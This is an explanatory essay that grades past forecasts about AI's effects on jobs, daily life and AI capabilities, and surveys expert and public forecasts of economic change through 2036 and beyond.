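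In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made the best-known failed forecast about jobs. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, and American regulators have cleared hundreds of tools that do this. But hospitals still want radiologists, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26 percent over the coming decades.

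In June 2026 Hinton gave two reasons for the mistake. The first was that hospitals do more scans when AI makes them quicker and cheaper to read. The second was that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent all day interpreting scans. Most radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, which Hinton had left out.

Economists made broader claims. According to Levy (2021), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation within about 20 years. In 2016 a White House report estimated that automation could threaten 80 to 100 percent of heavy-truck driving jobs. The country had about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers that year and more than 2 million in 2024. Both estimates concerned what machines might be able to do rather than how many people would be laid off, and the first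 covers the period to about 2033. But many people read them as forecasts of mass unemployment, and as such they have done badly so far.

More cautious forecasters got jobs right. Stanford's AI100 panel wrote in *Employment and Workplace* that AI would probably replace tasks before jobs and that employment would change gradually. In 2018 Scott Alexander predicted no obvious sign of large-scale technological unemployment by 2023, though he expected everyone to claim otherwise. He reviewed his predictions in Astral Codex Ten (2023), when American unemployment was at its lowest in over 50 years, and gave his AI section an A.

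Alexander also attached probabilities to specific events, so it is possible to check that grade. The usual measure is the Brier score,

B = average of (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Six of Alexander's questions on AI had a yes-or-no answer:

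| Event by 2023 | Probability | Happened? | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average person can hail a driverless car in one US city | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The same in five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Driverless trucks have replaced 5% of US truckers | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| An average person can buy a driverless car for under $100,000 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| AI beats a top player at the game StarCraft | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
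| A particular AI safety institute still exists | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

The average is 0.06, which is very good, though six questions are too few to separate skill from luck. On 13 yes-or-no questions about American politics, Alexander scored 0.22, barely better than answering 50 percent every time. A third of that error comes from the question of whether the Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Alexander gave this a 1 percent chance, and it happened in 2022.

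### Social scientists in the pandemic

Professionals have done no better at forecasting social change than the blogger did at forecasting politics. Igor Grossmann and many colleagues tested social scientists' forecasts during the pandemic and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. They gave teams several years of monthly American data on up to 12 subjects, including life satisfaction, political polarization and prejudice. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast each of the next 12 months. Six months later the organizers supplied new data, and 120 teams, some of them new, made forecasts or updated old ones.

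Grossmann and colleagues compared the teams with three simple methods. The first averages past values. The second, a random walk, treats every change as unpredictable, so it predicts that next month will be like this one. The third draws a straight line through the past data and extends it. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than these methods, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject, came from several disciplines, based their forecasts on past data and kept their models simple.

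Cendri Hutcherson and colleagues (2023) reported on an easier forecasting task in *American Psychologist*. In spring 2020, they asked 717 scientists and 394 other Americans only which way various social and psychological measures would move, then compared the answers with data from six months and a year later. The scientists did about as well as chance, and those who considered themselves experts on a particular question did no better on it. Six months into the pandemic, another group of scientists also did about as well as chance when asked which way the same measures had already moved.

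These studies covered a year or less of an unusual period, so they can't give an error rate for ten-year forecasts. They do support starting from the time diaries, which serve as a baseline for 2036 as Grossmann's simple methods did for 2021. A forecaster who expects people to become much lonelier, for example, needs better evidence than professional intuition.

### Forecasts about AI itself

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have almost the opposite record. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like," a year-by-year story of future events. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called it "frighteningly accurate."

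Kokotajlo expected companies to spend over $100 million on training a model and earn it back in 2023, which happened. He expected that by 2025, making models bigger would matter less than letting them work longer before answering, in groups that checked each other's work. He expected the age of the AI assistant to begin in 2026. In his story, hundreds of millions of people talked to chatbots, and AI had no visible effect on economic growth. More than a billion people now use AI.

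Most of the mistakes were about the world outside the AI models. Kokotajlo expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but most of the factories were late. His story also had AI propaganda becoming so effective that American liberals and conservatives ended up on separate internets. Neither reviewer could find much sign of this, though Kokotajlo thinks the propaganda may be harder to detect than to produce.

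This is a single story that people remember because it came true. A fairer test scores many forecasters, whether or not they were right. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
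| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
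| AI solves a mathematical problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's, but still far too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

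That explains how AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) could reach the opposite conclusion. It tracks the loudest public predictions and marks four of the five that have come due as missed. One is Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. At his company the share had passed 80 percent by May 2026, so the forecast had the date wrong but was roughly right about the change. Another missed forecast, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, was much further off. Because the Ledger deliberately collects bold claims, its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

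A survey of forecasts for 2025 is a better challenge to Todd. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the participants' combined forecast was about right on AI tests, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way of tracking the "AI 2027 worldview," so the participants may already have expected fast progress.

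Expertise doesn't reliably improve forecasts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the answers that 169 people gave in 2022 to 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

### Does the pattern hold?

These results suggest that forecasters underestimate AI's progress and overestimate how much it will change homes, streets and jobs. Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI were right, but that the growth, job losses and changes to daily life that others predicted have not yet happened.

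The forecasts overestimated change most consistently on the streets, where Frey, the World Economic Forum's executives and the Stanford panel all expected too much of driverless cars. The record on jobs is more mixed. The dramatic forecasts failed, but Alexander, Kokotajlo and the Stanford panel correctly expected little change. Todd and most of the other forecasters also expected no large effect on growth or employment by now.

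Use of AI doesn't fit this pattern. More people took up chatbots than forecasters expected, and spending on AI was also higher. Forecasters have been too cautious about software that runs on devices people already own, and too bold about anything that needs new machines, legal permission or the replacement of a whole worker, so their errors don't divide neatly between technology and daily life.

### Why forecasters make these mistakes

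Part of the explanation is that slow early progress is easy to misread, as Todd admits to having done with AI test scores. Suppose AI scores 2 percent on a new test and 4 percent six months later. Someone who expects two more points every half-year will forecast 12 percent two years after that. If the score doubles every half-year instead, it will reach 64 percent. The two forecasts are almost the same at first, so someone who waits to see which is right will usually find out late.

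Changes in the home, by contrast, are easy to overestimate because several things have to go right in turn. Before robots wash the dishes in most kitchens, the AI has to work, a company has to build a reliable machine, its price has to fall, regulators have to allow it, and families have to want it. If each step has an 80 percent chance of happening within ten years, and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A forecaster who has just watched a good demonstration tends to consider only the first step and put the chance at 80 percent.

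Hinton's forecast about radiologists is an example of a third kind of mistake. People outside a profession tend to equate it with its most visible task, and forecasters rarely know the other tasks well enough to ask whether AI can do those too.

### Why the pattern might not continue

Some of the changes came late because they needed better AI. A driverless car has to recognize a construction closure, and a home robot has to pick up a sock it has never seen. If forecasters are still underestimating AI, they may now be too pessimistic about cars and robots. Kokotajlo calls it a myth that people who expect fast AI progress are too optimistic about the physical world, pointing out that the 2021 story had no self-driving cars and no humanoid robots everywhere. On this view, the mistake about chip factories was not part of a pattern. This is a fair defense of one forecaster, but the 78 percent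 of executives who expected tens of millions of driverless cars were still too optimistic.

Forecasters also learn. Todd changed methods by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since. If everyone now assumes that AI will keep speeding up, they could start to overestimate it. But some recent forecasts have still been too low. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted that AI would probably not be able to play a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. In June, an AI finished one in about 50 hours.

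Forecasts of change in daily life have sometimes been too low. Even the economists who predicted that working from home would last slightly underestimated it. Someone who discounted every such forecast because those for driverless cars had been too high would have wrongly expected office workers to be back at their desks by 2023.

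## What forecasters now expect for the 2030s

Forecasters could again underestimate AI itself or overestimate its effect on daily life in the 2030s. Their most detailed forecasts are about the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

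The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited finished it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates. The researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of economist who answered less often, such as North Americans and people with long careers. Weighting can't correct for opinions, so if economists who find AI exciting were more willing to spend eight hours on the survey, the results lean toward their views.

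### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do.

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can book a family vacation. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help.
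- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can, and robots can unload the dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people.
- **Rapid:** No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI, and AI can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can clean up after a meal in any home in the world and fix the plumbing while they are at it.

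Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the closest match to reality. The table shows the average probabilities and the median forecast of yearly growth in 2045–2049 if progress is rapid.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 4.0% |
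| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 4.5% |

A 14 percent chance that the rapid scenario fits best is higher than the chance that everything in it comes true.

The best AI models often finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, so by December 2026 AI had roughly reached the slow scenario for programming, four years early. Home robots such as NEO are still behind even the slow scenario.

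### Growth, jobs and income

Economists made one set of forecasts based on their own beliefs about AI and another that assumed rapid AI progress. The table shows their median answers. Growth is the yearly average over the previous five years, and income is in 2023 dollars.

| Measure, United States | Recent | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
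| Labor force participation | 61.8% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Growth of 2.5 percent sounds unexciting, but most official and private forecasters expect about 2 percent for the late 2020s.

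Even in the rapid scenario, the forecasts are within the range the United States has seen before. Economic growth averaged about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, and labor force participation was below 60 percent in the 1960s, when fewer women had jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the richest tenth last held 80 percent of the country's wealth in 1939. No group's median forecast came close to the 30 percent annual growth that theorists call explosive. Economists mostly cited slow adoption, an aging population and shortages of chips and power as limits on growth. People who expected much faster growth were counting on scientific breakthroughs, and some of them doubted that American output would still be a meaningful measure in such a world.

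Economists also expected that, if progress is rapid, care and service industries would employ 57 percent of the labor force in 2050, up from 46 percent now. Manufacturing, construction and mining would shrink from 13 to 8 percent. Office industries would stay at about 20 percent, which is surprising because the scenario assumes that AI outperforms every paralegal and bookkeeper by 2030. Superforecasters expected the office share to fall to 16 percent.

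Government policy could affect labor force participation about as much as AI. Economists thought a basic income of $1,000 a month would lower participation in 2030 by 2 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the difference they expected between slow and rapid AI progress.

### Reading the forecasts for 2036

Karger and colleagues asked nothing about 2036. The simplest estimate is a straight line between the two dates they did ask about. The start of 2036 is six of the twenty years from 2030 to 2050, so

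F(2036) = F(2030) + 0.3 × (F(2050) − F(2030))

For participation, this gives 61.0 − 0.3 × 2.7, or 60.2 percent. With rapid progress it gives 57.9 percent.

Allowing for unemployment, the share of people with a job would fall from 59.7 percent in late 2025 to 57.2 percent, or to 54.4 percent if progress is rapid. If workers' hours stayed the same, the average American would work about 8 minutes less a day than in 2025, or 18 minutes less in the rapid scenario. Since 32 minutes of the day had already shifted by 2025, the total change would be at most 40 minutes, or 50 in the rapid scenario. A change of 40 minutes counts as continuity, and one of 50 minutes barely counts as large.

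By the same method, total output at the start of 2036 would be about 31 percent above its 2025 level, or 44 percent if progress is rapid.

A straight-line estimate is least reliable for the rapid scenario. AI has until the end of 2030 to reach the level described, but the 2030 forecasts are for the start of that year, so they describe an economy that may not have the most capable systems yet. Most of the later fall in participation could come in the early 2030s or not until the 2040s. If all of it came by 2036, people would work about 27 minutes less than in 2025, and the total would be up to 59 minutes.

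The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that participation will be below 45 percent by 2050. If it fell to 45 percent as early as 2036, average work would drop by 58 minutes, bringing the total to about 90 minutes, the threshold for a break.

### Why economists disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that economists disagree about growth mostly because some expect very capable AI and others don't. Karger and colleagues concluded instead that experts disagree more about the economic effects of capable AI than about whether it will arrive.

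Differing views on how likely rapid AI progress is explain little of the economists' disagreement about growth up to 2030. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario less than a 7 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Because rapid progress adds less than one percentage point to growth, going from 7 to 20 percent raises a forecaster's expected growth by only about 0.1 points. Even when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

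The researchers then divided the variance, a standard measure of how widely the forecasts spread, among three sources. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. For participation in 2050, disagreement within the same scenario made up 40 percent, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.2 percent.

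The division merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about how far AI will get as disagreement about its effects. Two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may also have different technology in mind. The researchers accept this second point but doubt that it explains much, because the written answers were fairly consistent. People who departed from the description mostly imagined AI that thinks well and robots that lag behind.

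If the finding holds, good evidence of how firms and workers use an impressive new model should change a forecast for 2036 more than the model's release.

### A panel that answers again and again

Most surveys catch people once. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has gone back to the same people about once a month since June 2025 and is due to continue through 2028. It started with more than 300 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many of the questions have answers that anyone can check later. (The panel is also the source of the forecast that 30 percent of American adults will use AI for companionship every day by 2040.)

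In its early waves, the panel asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each of the same three scenarios in December 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute mistakenly presented in its first report as a 23 percent chance of that scenario.

Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may well be 90 percent. Similarly, someone who is nearly certain of moderate progress could still expect a fifth of the panel to vote for "rapid". The institute rewrote the passage to describe the figure as an expected share of panelists.

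In spring 2026 the panel forecast how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave, on average, a 35 percent chance to level 8 (the technology of the century, such as electricity), 24 percent to level 9 (a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture) and 11 percent to level 10 (on a par with the rise of humans). Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers.

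Experts therefore see about a 70 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. The scale measures overall importance and has no unit, so a high rating does not necessarily predict that daily life will be transformed. Electricity took many decades to become that important, and someone who rates AI at level 8 could be thinking mainly of its use in laboratories and armies.

The panel is cautious about when AI will match skilled professionals. The question concerned AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25 percent chance that this happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20 percent chance by 2039, so the chance by 2036 must be lower.

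### Healthier and richer, but no happier

In June and July 2026 the panel forecast the possible benefits of AI. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Rapid progress would raise economic growth in rich countries to 5 percent a year in 2050, from about 2 percent recently.

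Most of these gains would come long after 2036, but there are nearer-term forecasts for happiness. When pollsters ask people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average answer is 5.44. Forecasters mostly expect 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI improves. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the US average to fall from 6.7 to 6.5 by 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

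Average scores on this scale can stay flat even when daily life changes a lot. The worldwide average hardly moved during the pandemic, when millions of people stopped commuting and saw far less of their friends. People seem to judge their lives by what has become normal, so the happiness forecast isn't enough to determine whether daily life in 2036 will resemble that of 2016.

The panel also expected American chatbot users to want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A few heavy users push up that average, so it isn't directly comparable to the $48 that the median user wanted to give up Facebook for a month.

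### What 301 volunteers thought about 2035

*Being Human in 2035* (Anderson and Rainie, 2025) is the survey with the target date closest to 2036, and it covers the right subject, but it uses the weakest method. Elon University invited more than 2,000 technology experts to say how AI will change people over ten years, and 301 replied. Of those, 61 percent expected deep or revolutionary change in how people think and behave. Half expected the overall effect to be about equally good and bad, 23 percent expected it to be mostly bad, and 16 percent mostly good.

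They also considered twelve human traits and expected AI to mostly harm nine of them, including empathy, mental well-being and the willingness to think hard about complicated things. They were more hopeful about curiosity, creativity and decision-making. Among the panel's experts, 58 percent also expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions.

Anderson and Rainie call the exercise a nonscientific canvass. People with dramatic views about AI are probably keener to write about it, so the replies may overstate how many experts expect deep change. Suppose that only 800 of 2,000 invited experts, or 40 percent, expected it. If 23 percent of them replied, compared with 10 percent of the other 1,200, roughly 61 percent of the 300 or so answers would predict deep change.

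The 61 percent therefore doesn't show what technology experts in general believe. It also can't be judged right or wrong in 2035, because "deep and meaningful" has no defined measure. A canvass like this is better for collecting reasons. Nearly 200 people wrote essays, and several warned that AI entertainment and companions could become so well fitted to each person that spending time with other people feels like hard work, a danger the economic surveys didn't cover.

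### The chance that AI does half of office work by 2036

In June 2026, Scott Alexander forecast on Astral Codex Ten a 25 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. He also gave a 25 percent chance that the diffusion gap will be under 3 years and a 50 percent chance that it will be under 10. These forecasts can be used to calculate a figure for 2036.

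For AI to do half of knowledge work by 2036, the arrival date plus the gap must come to 2036 or earlier. If the two are independent, the chance is

P = Σ P(AI arrives in year t) × P(gap is at most 2036 − t)

Alexander gives only a few points on each curve. The simplest assumption for the years in between is that the chances rise evenly from one point to the next. If AI arrives in 2027, nine years remain until 2036, and the chance of closing the gap in that time is 25 + 25 × 6/7, or 46.4 percent.

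| When AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs | Chance | Years left | Chance that the gap closes in time | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 25% | 9 | 46.4% | 11.6% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | 8 to 2 | 31.5% on average | 7.9% |
| 2035 or 2036 | 4.5% | 1 or 0 | 4.2% on average | 0.2% |
| Total | | | | 19.7% |

The result is roughly one in five. This is compatible with the scenario Alexander considers most likely, in which such AI arrives in 2031 and automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. The late 2030s are mostly after 2036, and even the most likely single scenario can be improbable.

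This calculation assumes that when capable AI arrives is independent of how quickly people adopt it, which is a big assumption. The chance would be 36 percent if early AI always came with quick adoption, and close to zero if it always came with slow adoption. Alexander's argument that very capable AI could install itself suggests a figure somewhat above 20 percent. But more than half of the total depends on AI reaching the required level by the end of 2027, which Epoch AI's tests make doubtful. If 2027 ends without such AI, the same calculation gives about 11 percent.

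Alexander's dates also assume no catastrophe and no international pause. Experts on the panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A pause is a much bigger qualification, because Alexander thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed one while people can still stop a hostile AI.

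The panel's dates imply less than a 20 percent chance of the necessary AI by 2036. Combined with Alexander's figures for the gap, they would lower the chance that AI has transformed daily life by then to under 10 percent. However, the panel's dates are for AI that beats the best professionals in every field, and AI could take over half of office work without doing that.

Half of knowledge work is also much less than half of all work. If the 37 percent of American jobs that people can do entirely from home represent knowledge work, half of them come to about 18 percent of jobs, or 37 minutes of the average day. If none of the displaced workers found other work, the total change since 2016 would be about 69 minutes, which is large but not a break from the past. In the fastest cases, however, AI would be doing well over half of knowledge work by 2036.

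### Do these forecasts lean too much on the past?

Karger and colleagues showed charts of past data next to their questions, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the answers too close to past trends.

Events have also quickly overtaken several forecasts. In April 2026 the panel began forecasting how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success, as measured by the testing group METR. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. In 2025 the panel's median expert had given a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026.

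Forecasters have raised their expectations of AI. When the panel considered the rapid scenario in February 2026, its median economist put it at 20 percent, twice the median in the survey by Karger and colleagues. The samples differed, and the panel's practice of asking for vote shares may also have affected the result. But superforecasters who answered the same question twice also raised their average rating of AI's importance, from 7.5 in summer 2025 to 7.9 in spring 2026. Todd found that superforecasters had previously underestimated AI more than the other groups had.

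The economic forecasts have been more accurate so far. A straight line from the economists' starting point to their 2030 forecast gives a labor force participation rate of about 62.0 percent in November 2026, close to the actual 61.8 percent. Their forecast that AI would assist 10.1 percent of work hours in 2030 looks too low, since the share will pass that level in late 2028 at the recent pace. But the panel's experts expected 18 percent in 2030, which now looks too high unless AI use grows faster.

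Doubling the odds of rapid progress did not change the economic forecasts much either. The panel's economists still expected growth of 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, and 3.0 percent if progress is rapid, slightly below the other survey's 3.3 percent. The objection is therefore weak if it is only about the speed of AI. A reader who is certain of the rapid scenario and accepts the economists' view of its effects could still expect only 18 minutes less work a day in 2036.

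Anyone who expects much more than that must believe that economists underestimate what such AI would do once it exists. The computer scientists on the panel do expect more. If progress is rapid, their median forecast for participation in 2050 is 50 percent, compared with 55 percent among the economists. They probably understand the technology better, but the person who made the failed prediction about radiologists also understood it very well and misjudged what the job involves.

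AI might eventually help settle this. Specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will follow if something else happens first. How people will spend their days if AI can do most office jobs is a conditional question, and nobody has yet had the chance to check an AI's answer to such a question ten years later.
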